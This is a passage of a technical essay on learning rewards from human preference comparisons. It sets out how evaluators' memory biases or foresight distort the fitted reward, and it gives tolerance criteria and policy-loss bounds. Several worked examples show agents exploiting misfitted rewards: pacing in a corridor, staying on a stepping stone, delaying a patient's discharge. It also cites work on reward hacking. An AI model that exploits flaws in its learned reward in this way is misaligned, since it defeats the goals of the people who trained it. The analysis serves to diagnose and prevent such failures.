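The average, best-step, worst-step, last-step and peak-end rules all ignore duration. Under each of them, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the verdict on every clip by c, however long the clip is. The differences between verdicts stay the same, so even a program that knows the rule cannot determine c by comparing clips. It needs an outside reference, such as an evaluator who can say whether a clip is better or worse than nothing happening.

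The summed-reward model again settles on a definite answer. Take an evaluator who averages, and suppose that the steps are independent, the log-odds are small, and the length of a clip is unrelated to the quality of its steps. Let μ be the average step reward in the clips and n̄ their average length. The fitted reward is then

r̂(x) = [r(x) − μ] / n̄.

An extra step of average quality leaves the expected verdict unchanged, so the fitted rewards must average zero. A step that is better than average by s raises the verdict on an n-step clip by s/n. Longer clips count for more in the fit because they contain more steps. Weighting s/n by n and dividing by the average length n̄ gives the step a fitted reward of s/n̄.

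The zero point of the fitted reward is therefore the average quality of the clips and does not depend on whether a step is good or bad in itself.

 

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes a program that learns to plan holidays from customers' star ratings, which may follow the peak-end rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that customers rate a holiday by its average day, that days worth 1 and 3 are equally common, and that holidays last four days on average. The fitted rewards are −0.25 for a day worth 1 and +0.25 for a day worth 3. If the planner can add ten more days worth 1 each, it sends the customer home instead because each extra day has a negative fitted reward, and the customer loses 10 units of enjoyment.

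Now suppose the episodes are hospital stays, with days worth −1 and −3. The comparisons and fitted rewards are the same as before, except that +0.25 is now assigned to the days worth −1. An agent that could discharge the patient would delay discharge for as long as it could provide such days.

These errors can still occur when segments run past the end of an episode and the reward there is fixed at zero. If evaluators ignore the extra steps or average them in, their choices give the program wrong information about what those steps are worth.

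Under the peak rule, the error always favours continuing, because another step can raise the peak but never lower it. With the earlier rewards of −10, 0 and 1, and clips split evenly between four and five steps, the average step is worth −3, but a fifth step raises the expected verdict by 0.15. For small log-odds, the fitted rewards are −0.09, 0.15 and 0.39. An agent that can either stop or alternate between steps worth −10 and 0 will keep going, because each pair of steps has a fitted reward of 0.06, even though its true reward is −10.

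It is uncertain how often people neglect duration this completely. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* allows that duration may matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected. Xie and Li found that learners who did a longer task remembered it no more or less fondly than those who did a shorter one, but they caution that the longer task also had more words and that their sample may have been too small to show a difference.

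The effect extends beyond pain. In an experiment in *The Hedonics of Debt*, participants considered car loans that raised the total price by up to 40%. They were much less willing to buy when the increase came from larger monthly or final payments, but not significantly less willing when it came from a longer loan.

Short clips may be safer for two reasons. *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites evidence that peaks and endings have more influence in longer sequences, and the fitted reward flattens low rewards more as H grows. But short clips rarely show a whole episode, so they provide little evidence about when the agent should stop.

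## Endings that matter because of what comes next

The evaluators considered so far look back over a clip and give some moments too much weight. An evaluator may also sensibly favour a good ending because more reward is likely to follow the last state after the clip stops. For example, a chess player comparing two stretches of play will look at the final positions, even though neither stretch has produced a win.

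Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and ends up heading for the wall, moments before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because its steps all have zero reward (the crash has not happened yet) and the scrape has negative reward. Most people would probably still prefer the second clip. Memory bias can't explain that preference, because none of the rules discussed so far rates the second clip higher when the first has no losses.

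### Segment regret and bootstrapped return

Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the highest expected sum of rewards that an agent can collect from s onwards. Suppose that a segment starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_H, that each action has a certain outcome, and that there is no discounting. Knox and colleagues define its regret as

regret(σ) = V(s₀) − [G(σ) + V(s_H)].

A segment's regret is the reward the agent lost through its actions in that segment. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. In the regret model, the log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ are regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁).

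If outcomes are random, the definition uses Q(s,a), the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage of the action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Segment regret is minus the sum of the advantages in the segment. It measures the quality of decisions rather than luck, so buying a lottery ticket with a negative expected return increases regret even if the ticket wins.

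Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different score, the bootstrapped return:

G(σ) + V(s_H).

This score ignores the value of the starting state. Here V means, more loosely, the future reward the evaluator expects, whether or not that expectation is correct.

To apply both models to the car, suppose the scrape has a reward of −5, the coming crash has a reward of −100, and the best possible outcome for a car in danger is a scrape.

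| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −100 | 0 |
| Segment regret | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |

Both models favour the escape, while the summed-reward model favours the clip that is about to end in a crash.

### Why foresight can be harmless when recency is not

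When outcomes are certain, negative segment regret can be written as a sum over steps:

−regret(σ) = Σ [r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the state that follows s. The intermediate values cancel, leaving G(σ) + V(s_H) − V(s₀). The summed-reward model can therefore fit these choices exactly, with the fitted reward

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

plus the usual constant if all clips have the same length. Apart from that constant, this is potential shaping with Φ = V, since terminal states have a value of zero. The fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, even though the evaluator does not sum.

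The evaluator's estimates of V don't have to be right. If the evaluator replaces V with any function U that is zero at terminal states, the extra terms U(s′) − U(s) are still potential shaping. An evaluator can therefore wildly overrate some states and still teach a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as they credit a clip only with the change in estimated value from its first state to its last.

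Recency weighting offers no such protection, although it can produce the same choices as foresight. The earlier evaluator with weights (0.5, 1) prefers rewards of (0, 3) to (5, 0) with log-odds of 0.5. If both clips start in the same state, an evaluator with foresight makes the same choices when the (0, 3) clip ends in a state worth 2.5 more than the other clip's last state, because 3 − 5 + 2.5 = 0.5. In both cases the summed-reward model favors the (0, 3) path by 0.5, and the agent takes it. The agent gains 0.5 if the evaluator had foresight, but loses 2 if the evaluator had a recency bias and the two last states are worth the same.

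Discounting complicates the exact fit. The discounted version of segment regret multiplies the advantage at step t by γ^t, where t starts at zero. A program that sums rewards without discounting then has the same problem as with an evaluator who has a primacy bias, except that the weights apply to advantages instead of rewards.

### What comparisons based on regret determine

Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on segment regret identify the optimal policies. Suppose an evaluator favours the segment with lower regret more than half the time and is indifferent when regrets are equal. If the evaluator compares every pair of segments of some fixed length an unlimited number of times, then any reward and discount factor that best fit the choices have the same optimal policies as the true ones.

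The proof uses the fact that the minimum regret is zero. The evaluator ranks a segment highest exactly when every action in it is optimal. Every optimal action appears in such a segment, so the highest-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state, regardless of how strong the preferences are.

Segment regret works in three settings where the summed-reward model can fail even if evaluators do sum: noiseless choices, episodes of varying length, and one-step clips with an unknown discount factor. Suppose the choice is between a safe 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. An evaluator who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe result, because gambling was the right decision. If the win were worth only 9, the evaluator would rank both below it, so the right action can be identified even from noiseless choices. This requires the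 version of regret that ignores luck. The formula for deterministic outcomes scores the lucky and unlucky results differently, so it has the same weakness as the sum.

When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are optimal. If it does, it also changes which segments have zero regret, and therefore evaluators' choices. Even choices between one-step clips reveal what matters about the discount factor, because the value of the next state depends on it.

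The theorem guarantees the right optimal policies but not the true reward. Each action has the same advantage under r(s,a) as under r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), so no comparison based on regret can distinguish the two rewards. The difference matters if someone uses the learned reward in another environment where an action leads to a different state, because the old bonus V(s′) still rewards the agent for reaching a state it no longer reaches.

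### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the episode. Ordinary road cost 1 per step and brick cost 2, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward that participants were supposed to have in mind.

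Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on held-out choices | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
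| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Segment regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. In a more direct test, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in sums. People tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so the sum alone can't account for their choices.

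The researchers also learned rewards from the data and computed the resulting policies. They split the preferences into groups of various sizes and counted a policy as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though those learned with segment regret almost always earned slightly more. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, segment regret produced near-optimal policies more often.

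In one respect, these results make the summed-reward model look better than it should. With only the first batch of data, the model always did worse than random behaviour, so the researchers collected a second batch purely to help it. But the participants had been trained on the task, and the researchers had excluded about two-thirds of the people they recruited. The comparison of losses also doesn't include any memory rule, so it is evidence that people look ahead, but not that they lack a recency bias.

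Other researchers have adopted the finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate simulated human preferences, on the grounds that labels based on summed rewards don't match human judgments.

### When a program mistakes the advantage for the reward

If people judge by regret but a program assumes that they sum rewards over time, it learns the advantage function. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the program then uses this function as a reward.

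An agent that uses a perfectly learned advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. The best action in every state has a reward of zero and all others have negative rewards, so the highest possible return is zero, and the agent gets it by choosing the best action each time. This holds for any discount factor. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the summed-reward model works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on the same result, noting that such a reward still leads to an equivalent optimal policy.

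The constant again causes the problem. The terms V(s′) − V(s) cancel around any loop, so the loop's fitted sum is its true sum plus the constant times the number of steps. Suppose an agent in a corridor loses 1 per step until it reaches the exit. A step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If 60% of the steps in the clips lead away, the average is −1.2, and normalizing the learned reward to a mean of zero adds 1.2 to every step. Pacing back and forth then earns 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 every two steps, so the agent never leaves.

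In 1,080 training runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's sum was a good predictor of such failures. The agent avoids ending the episode when the sum is positive, and always ends it when the sum is negative, even if it should continue. Adding clips that run past the end of an episode pushed the best learned advantage in each state towards zero and greatly improved the results, but did not remove the bias completely. A program that picks the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest.

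The same interpretation applies to language models. Developers usually collect comparisons of single responses and then train the model to maximise the score of each response separately. This amounts to using a discount factor of zero, even though conversations continue. If the learned score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response is optimal for the whole conversation without assuming a discount factor of zero. This interpretation depends on people judging responses by regret, which the delivery study did not test.

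### When a program mistakes value for reward

The result is much worse when evaluators judge by bootstrapped return, because this score lacks the term −V(s₀). With one-step clips and deterministic transitions, the score is r(s,a) + V(s′), which equals Q(s,a) if the evaluator's V is correct. The summed-reward model fits these choices exactly by using Q as the reward. Every step in a high-value state then earns a high reward, even if the agent makes no progress.

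Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a version of this error in which the reward depends only on the state. An evaluator compares two transitions from the same state, and the program assigns each transition the reward of the state it reaches. The log-odds of the evaluator's choice equal the difference in value, V, between the two new states. If the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward must equal V plus a constant.

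The example has three states. An agent in a waiting state can try to move to a stepping stone, with a reward of −1 per step, and from there to a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state. In the table, each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with probability 1/15, the goal has a reward of 20, and values are relative to the waiting state.

| | Waiting state | Stepping stone | Goal | Average per step if the agent keeps moving | Average per step if it stays on the stepping stone |
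|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Value used as reward | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 |

An agent that maximises the fitted reward stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. An evaluator who judged by regret would not cause this, because the advantage of staying is −2.1, compared with 0 for moving on.

Even partial confusion can trap the agent. With these numbers, a reward that is 87% true reward and 13% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can stay in a promising, unrewarding state indefinitely.

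Marklund and colleagues see this pattern in an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

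With longer clips, the fitted reward combines reward and value in proportions that depend on which clips people compare. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions in the same state, the first worth 0 and the second 0.5. If the first action usually appears in clips that end in a state worth 1, and the second in clips that end in a state worth −1, those clips score 1 and −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the training data, the program will learn to rate the first action higher, even though it is worse.

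### What evaluators have to know

Segment regret assumes that evaluators can recognise optimal behaviour, a demanding assumption when people want AI to make better decisions than they can. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. The person therefore considers a step left from the left edge excellent. A program that treats the person's regret as correct gives that step a high reward, so the robot walks into the wall.

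When a person scores an action by where it is supposed to lead instead of the state it actually reaches, the error is no longer potential shaping, so it does more damage than a wrong estimate of V.

The bootstrapped-return model handles such beliefs by learning two functions, r for the evaluator's goals and V for what the evaluator expects. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r captures the evaluator's goals if the evaluator's preferences over endless futures follow some reward function and the evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when its imagined continuation is preferable. This holds even if the imagined continuation is wrong. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, the method recovered the same reward from two artificial evaluators, only one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

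Segment regret has more support from human data. Knox and colleagues deliberately made optimal behaviour hard to work out in the delivery task, and regret still described people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did. They also tried the bootstrapped return with optimal values, and learning with segment regret did as well or better. But this did not fully test Marklund and Van Roy's model, which uses the evaluator's own expectations rather than optimal values.

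*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a third option, in which evaluators add the future reward they expect the agent they are watching to earn. Suppose a clumsy robot arrives at a narrow bridge with a reward on the far side. That state is valuable for a skilled robot but not for one that is likely to fall off. Evaluators need only guess how this robot will continue, which is easier than knowing what an ideal robot would do. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining its likely future, but it uses that idea as a basis for regret.

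### Comparisons that separate foresight from memory

Experimenters can tell foresight from a recency bias by showing evaluators pairs of clips with equal rewards, including equal final rewards, but different prospects. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes such a pair, in which neither robot reaches the treasure but one moves towards it and the other moves away. Two more pairs can separate the explanations further. In all three pairs below, each clip has two steps and each step has a reward of -1, apart from a coin worth 1 in the second pair.

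- **Different prospects:** both robots start four steps from the goal. The first moves two steps closer and the second moves two steps away.
- **Different order:** both robots start in the same place and end in the same place. The first collects a coin on its last step and the second on its first step.
- **Different starts:** both robots end four steps from the goal. The first began six steps away and the second began two steps away.

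The table gives the log-odds of choosing the first clip, with recency weights of 0.5 and 1.

| Evaluator | Different prospects | Different order | Different starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recency weighting or peak-end | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Segment regret | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluators may well combine foresight with a recency bias, in which case they would show a preference in both of the first two pairs. The third pair is the most important for the summed-reward model because it tests whether evaluators subtract the value of the starting state. If they do, the model learns a shaped reward with the right optimal policies; otherwise, it may learn to reward the agent for staying in promising states.

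A preference in the first pair could also mean that people value visible progress for its own sake. Experimenters could test this by telling some participants that the robot will be switched off after the last frame. The robot would then have no future prospects, so a preference based on foresight should disappear, while a liking for progress should remain. A memory bias might grow stronger, since the last frame would feel like a real ending.

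## Whether the learned reward still yields a nearly optimal policy

An evaluator who does not sum may still teach a reward with the right optimal policies, as evaluators with foresight can. Skalse and Abate give an exact test for this that applies to any kind of data. Let f(r) be the data the program's model predicts for reward r, and let g(r) be the data the evaluator actually produces. For comparisons, both are lists of choice probabilities, with f(r) computed from the summed-reward model and g(r) from the evaluator's own rule. The program is given g(r) and learns some reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). The model f tolerates the evaluator g if, for every r, every such r̂ has the same optimal policies as r.

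### The exact criterion

Assume that f would lead to the right optimal policies if the evaluator summed, and that the evaluator never produces data that f rules out. Then f tolerates g exactly when

g(r) = f(t(r)) for every reward r,

where t is a change to the reward that never alters the optimal policies. In other words, the evaluator has to choose like someone who sums a harmlessly altered reward.

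If g(r) = f(t(r)), the program returns a reward r̂ with f(r̂) = f(t(r)), so r̂ has the same optimal policies as t(r), and therefore as r. Conversely, if f tolerates g, we can define t(r) for each r as one of the rewards the program might return. By assumption, t(r) has the same optimal policies as r.

Scaling and potential shaping are harmless changes, but there are others. According to Skalse and Abate, r₂ has the same optimal policies as r₁ exactly when some function ψ of the state satisfies

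E[r₂(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under r₁ and for no others. Here ψ is the value function under the new reward, and it can be anything. Actions that were not optimal can become as bad as one likes.

The table applies the criterion to several evaluators. It assumes clips of equal length and an environment where the constant such clips leave undetermined does no harm.

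| Evaluator | Altered reward t(r) that would explain the choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | r/H | Tolerated |
| Judges by segment regret (certain outcomes, no discounting) | r + V(s′) − V(s) | Tolerated |
| Recency weighting, each state at one position | w_t r | Not tolerated |
| Recency weighting, states at several positions | None | Not covered |
| Peak rule | Usually none | Not covered |

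Recency weighting fails in the third row because multiplying rewards by w_t can change the optimal policy, as it did for paths A and B. A single reward for which this happens is enough for failure, even if the evaluator would teach the right policy for most other rewards.

### Choices that no summed reward can produce

The last two rows violate the assumption that g's data is possible under f. Skalse and Abate make this assumption because a program's response to data that is impossible under f depends on how the program works, and they wanted results that hold for every program.

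The peak rule generally breaks the assumption because improving a step raises the rating only if that step becomes better than every other step. For example, no summed reward can give "good, good" and "good, dull" the same total and "dull, dull" a lower one.

One exception is when every clip has at most one step with positive reward and all its other steps have zero reward. The best step then equals the sum, so the peak evaluator makes the same choices as someone who sums. A task that gives a reward only once, for reaching a goal, meets this condition. The choices can differ when a clip contains several good steps, or both good and bad ones.

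When no summed reward could have produced the data, the summed-reward model still converges to the fitted reward, so what matters is whether the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as r. With randomly cut clips, independent steps and small log-odds, recency weighting gives a scaled copy of r, which has the same optimal policies, although the original criterion does not cover this case. The peak rule flattens the differences between bad steps, so the fitted reward does not keep the optimal policies of r.

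Sometimes no model of the evaluator could succeed. Skalse and Abate prove that if any model tolerates g, then a program that interprets g's data correctly can find the optimal policies. The kitchen robot's evaluator does not provide such data, because they chose the same way whether the penalty for a spill was 2 or 2,000. A better model of that evaluator would reveal that the penalty is unknown, but not its size.

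### A bound from the error at each step

The criterion does not distinguish an agent that loses 0.01 from one that loses everything. One can bound the policy loss directly when the fitted reward is close to a scaled copy of the true reward.

Let every episode have H steps, and suppose that for some positive c the fitted reward is within e of c times the true reward at every step:

|r̂(s,a) − c r(s,a)| ≤ e.

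Write J(π) for the expected true sum under policy π and Ĵ(π) for the expected fitted sum. Over H steps the errors add up to at most He, so Ĵ(π) and cJ(π) differ by at most He for every policy. Let π* be optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the fitted one. Then

cJ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − He ≥ Ĵ(π*) − He ≥ cJ(π*) − 2He.

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the fitted reward. Dividing by c bounds the policy loss by 2He/c. If episodes never end and the agent discounts by γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Because all episodes have the same length, we can also add any constant to r̂ before measuring e.

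We can test how good the bound is on the earlier evaluator, who judged two-step clips by the worst step, with bad, fair and good steps worth 0, 1 and 2. When 80% of the steps were fair, the fitted rewards were 0, 0.9 and 1.0. If we set c = 0.5 and subtract 0.2 from each fitted reward, the errors are −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. So e = 0.2, and the policy loss is at most 0.8 per step, or 8 in a ten-step episode.

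The agent can lose that much. Nine good steps and one bad one have the same fitted sum as ten fair steps, 9, so the agent may choose either. Their true sums are 18 and 10, so choosing the fair steps loses 8. With equal shares of bad, fair and good steps, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.3.

The bound requires the error to be small at every step the agent could take, not just on average. Suppose the fitted reward is correct except at one kind of step, which makes up a thousandth of the data and where it is 10 too high. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that can repeat this step may lose up to 10 each time. Maximising a learned reward tends to lead the agent towards the steps where that reward is too high.

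### A bound from the ratio of the weights

When each state has its own position, the fitted reward is w_t r, which may be far from any scaled copy of r. If no step reward is negative, a different argument still works. Let w_min and w_max be the smallest and largest weights, both positive. The fitted sum of any policy lies between w_min and w_max times its true sum, so

w_max J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) ≥ w_min J(π*).

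The learned policy therefore earns at least w_min/w_max of the optimum. With weights of 0.5 and 1, it earns at least half, and the agent that chose path B over path A earned 60%.

| Weights | Steps in the episode | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for four pictures by Lim and colleagues | 4 | 79% |
| g = 0.99 | 50 | 61% |
| g = 0.9 | 7 | 53% |
| g = 0.9 | 25 | 8% |
| g = 0.9 | 50 | 0.6% |

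For the bias that Lee and colleagues simulated, with g = 0.9 and 50 steps, the guarantee is nearly vacuous, and it cannot be improved without further assumptions. If one path gives a reward of 1 on its first step, another gives 0.006 on its last step, and all other rewards are zero, the agent takes the second path.

Capping the rewards rules out that example, but the loss can still be large. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. One episode earns 1 on each of the first 43 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 on each of the last 7 steps and nothing before. The fitted sum is 4.7 for the first episode and 5.2 for the second, so the agent picks the second and earns 7 instead of 43.

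Negative rewards are a problem only if episodes differ in length. If they all have H steps, we can measure every reward relative to the worst possible step. This subtracts the same amount from the fitted sum of every policy, and the guarantee then applies to what the agent earns above that floor. The guarantee is weak when the worst step is very bad. If a step can have a reward of −100, an agent that earns half of the possible amount above the floor may still do terribly.

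### What a peak evaluator will trade away

Neither bound gives a useful general limit for the peak rule. In the earlier example, steps worth −10, 0 and 1 were equally common, and the agent accepted the −10 to get a single 1. We can replace the 10 with a penalty C and let the clips have H steps.

For small log-odds, each fitted gap is the true gap times the probability that none of the other H − 1 steps beats the lower of the two rewards. The gaps are therefore C(1/3)^(H−1) and (2/3)^(H−1). The agent prefers one step worth 1 and one worth −C to two steps worth 0 whenever the second gap is larger, that is, whenever

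C < 2^(H−1).

Each such trade loses C − 1. In a choice between just these two options, the agent takes the worst one available.

| Clip length | Cost accepted for one +1, peak rule | Cost accepted for one +1, peak-end rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 4 | up to 1.75 |
| 5 | up to 16 | up to 1.87 |
| 10 | up to 512 | up to 1.26 |
| 25 | up to 16.8 million | up to 1.00 |

The limit also depends on how common the costly steps are. If they make up 10% of the steps and the other two kinds make up 45% each, the agent trained on five-step clips accepts costs of up to about 915. This limit grows to infinity as the costly steps become rarer, so no bound can depend on clip length alone.

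With β = 1 and five-step clips, raising the penalty C above 10 hardly changes the evaluators' choices or the fitted gaps, so larger log-odds do not help and no penalty is high enough to deter the agent.

The last column shows how much the results improve when the evaluator also considers the ending. With random cuts and the same assumptions as before, a unit of reward at the bottom of the scale counts at least 1/(H + 1) times as much as one at the top. Replacing the position weights with these factors shows that, in episodes of fixed length, the agent earns at least 1/(H + 1) of the possible reward above the floor, or a sixth for five-step clips. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any mix of steps.

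### When a small modelling error means a small reward error

The evaluators so far have been badly wrong, or at least very different from the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) considers models that are nearly right, in programs that learn from demonstrations. It shows that such a model can do much worse than a perfect one, but that under certain conditions it does nearly as well.

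They describe the reward with parameters θ and measure the modelling error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. Their negative result concerns environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred parameters is still more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters.

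The construction adds a tall, extremely narrow spike to the person's action probabilities at each recorded action. In one illustration, the probability density near a single recorded action is a billion times higher than the assumed model predicts, but only if θ is below 0.001. A narrow enough spike contains almost no probability, so the divergence is tiny. But the recorded action lies inside the spike, so under the correct model it is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, while under the assumed model it is not. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

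The positive result assumes that a single value of the reward parameter θ fits the data best, and that both the real and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave in θ. That is, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least some constant k. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as a parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. For example, if raising the reward for chocolate has started to make someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further cannot make them more likely to choose vanilla. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/k times the divergence, averaged over the states that the person visits. With k = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2.

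Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence for a person who discounts the future too heavily. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the model and 0.89 for the person, their formula gives a bound of 7.3. No policy over four actions can diverge from uniformly random choice by more than ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the bound is almost uninformative here, even though the discount factors are close.

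The experimental results are more encouraging than the formula. In three small grid worlds, a program inferred the reward for reaching a goal when the agent could stop at a nearer waypoint instead. The simulated demonstrators either discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated how often they would slip. With both kinds of demonstrator, the reward error rose with the divergence, and small divergences produced small errors. The pattern was the same in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There, the program had to infer the pad's location.

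Hong and colleagues also collected *Lunar Lander* demonstrations from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the program's model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. But in each of these experiments the program inferred a single number, and the researchers measured the error in that number rather than the policy loss. They chose this measure because the agent may later act in an unknown environment, where small reward errors can have large effects.

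A similar bound for comparisons requires a condition on the summed-reward model but none on the evaluator. At the true reward, the slope of the expected loss is the average, over pairs of clips, of the error in the predicted probability times the difference between the two clips in how often each step occurs. If the loss curves upwards by at least k between the true and the fitted reward, the distance between these rewards is at most the size of that slope divided by k.

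One example is the evaluator who judges two-step clips by the worst step, with good and bad steps worth 2 and 0 and all three pairs equally common. At the true gap of 2, the slope is 0.194 and the curvature is at least 0.094, so the fitted gap is within 2.1 of the true one. The actual error was 1.1. Halving the errors in the predicted probabilities would halve the bound if the curvature stayed the same. The curvature shrinks when evaluators are nearly unanimous, so large reward gaps weaken the guarantee.

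### Measuring the distance between rewards

The difference between two rewards' parameters can be a misleading guide to whether they yield similar policies. An evaluator who judges by segment regret teaches the reward r + V(s′) − V(s), which may be far from r at every step and still have the same optimal policies. Conversely, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are only 0.02 apart but make opposite behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure on these grounds. They add that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

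*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that avoid the problem. The name stands for standardised reward comparison. The version that Skalse and Abate used in their result about discount factors takes three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from r only by potential shaping, or by how they spread the same expected reward over random next states, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
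2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum. This removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the distance between the two results.

The distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the learned one. If policy π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under r̂, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A matching lower bound guarantees that if the distance is large, some such switch loses a lot of true reward. The constants depend on the environment.

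In these examples, the agent stays in one state and chooses a type of step each time. Shaping can then only add a constant to the reward, so the first step of the recipe is to subtract the mean. The last column gives the largest loss from switching to a policy that scores at least as well under the fitted reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

| True rewards | Fitted rewards | Distance | Largest loss |
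|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.67, 1 (worst-step rule, equal shares) | 0.09 | 17% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.9, 1 (worst-step rule, mostly fair steps) | 0.21 | 40% |
| −10, 0, 1 | 0, 0.12, 0.32 (peak rule, five-step clips) | 0.28 | 52% |

The loss is about 1.8 times the distance in all three rows. In each row, the fitted reward ranks the single steps correctly, so the agent would still behave optimally if it could always choose the best kind of step. The distance measures whether the fitted reward also ranks mixtures of steps correctly, which is a stricter test. Those rankings matter when the agent can't achieve the ideal policy or when training stops early.

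Skalse and Abate use this distance to extend their exact criterion to allow an error of up to ε. If f determines the ranking of policies when the evaluator follows f, then f tolerates g to within ε exactly when g(r) = f(t(r)) for some change t that moves no reward by more than ε. They also prove that a small modelling error doesn't guarantee a small distance. For any continuous model of how people act, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still lead to nearly identical policies.

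Comparisons have the same weakness. If one clip is worth 0.01 more than another and β = 1, the evaluator prefers it 50.25% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the preference. This also explains how Hong and colleagues could reach a more hopeful conclusion, because reversing such a small reward is a small error by their measure. The practical effect depends on what else the agent is rewarded for. If the reversed reward is the only one that the agent's actions affect, the agent will do the opposite of what the evaluator wants.

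### A constant bias over many episodes

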